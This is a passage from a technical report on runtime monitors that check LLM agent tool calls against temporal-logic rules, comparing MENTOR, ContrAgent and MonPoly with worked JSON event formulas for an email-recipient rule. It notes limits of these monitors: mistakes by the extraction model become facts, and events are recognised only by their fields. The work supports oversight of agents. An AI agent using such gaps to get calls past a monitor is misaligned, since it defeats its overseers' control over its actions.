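This is the violation formula in this report's notation. MENTOR states the rule in linear temporal logic, which has no variables over data, and tracks it separately for each pair of cities x and y that occurs. Checking the distance between Toronto and Chicago therefore doesn't satisfy the rule for a flight from Toronto to Montreal.

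MENTOR also uses Z3 for other conditions on arguments. After refusing a call, it can have the solver look for a permitted value to suggest to the agent. This is easier than listing every recipient currently allowed, because the solver needs only one value, even if infinitely many are permitted.

MENTOR uses a second language model to fill its relations from the user's request. For example, the model turns a trip request into a structured event with the cities, the travel class and a yes-or-no value for urgency. It can recognize mentions that a search pattern would miss, but its mistakes also enter the relations as facts that the rules use. In the developers' tests, small open-weight models did this badly until the developers trained one for it, while GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model, was good enough.

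ContrAgent's formulas have no variables over data. Before each step, program code evaluates a fixed list of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an argument equals a stored value or whether the target is untrusted, and the temporal formula uses only the results. This keeps every formula finite, but the program must handle any quantification over addresses. A rule such as "until the user withdraws this address" would need a new test that tracks withdrawals for each address, whereas MonPoly can express it with `SINCE`.

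### Tool calls as JSON events

Each of these systems has to convert tool calls into events before it can check them. For MonPoly, Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider, in *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, removed part of this step. Their extension reads events in JSON directly, guided by a signature that describes the records. For recorded emails, the signature could be:

```
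event EmailCall {function: string, args: Email}
Email {to: string, subject: string}
event Mention {address: string}
```

The word `event` marks the records that may appear as lines in the log:

```
@0  {"address": "ana"}
@40 {"function": "send_email", "args": {"to": "ana", "subject": "Minutes"}}
@55 {"function": "send_email", "args": {"to": "eve", "subject": "Invoice"}}
```

Each kind of event becomes a relation with a single column, which contains the whole record. This affects how an author has to write the address rule. The obvious formula compares the fields of the two records:

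```
EmailCall(c) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS m. (Mention(m) AND m.address = c.args.to)
```

It isn't monitorable, because c has no guard inside the brackets. The rule that an approver must differ from the requester failed for the same reason. The solution is to copy each address into a variable of its own:

```
(EXISTS c. (EmailCall(c) AND a = c.args.to)) AND NOT
  ONCE EXISTS m. (Mention(m) AND a = m.address)
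```

The equations give both sides of the anti-join the column a, and the formula reports eve at timestamp 55. Lima Graf and colleagues also define a shorter notation that matches fields inside the event, but their implementation doesn't support it, so rule writers have to write out the equations.

The monitor recognizes an event by its fields. If a tool for calendar invitations also has the arguments `to` and `subject`, its calls look like emails. The condition `c.function = "send_email"` separates them. If an email has several recipients, the logger can write one event for each, because the equation gives each row only one value.

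A signature also identifies arguments by name instead of position, so adding a field to a tool call doesn't force the author to renumber the arguments in every formula. But it can't find addresses in a user's message, so a separate program must still produce the `Mention` events. If that program misses an address, the monitor reports a legitimate email.
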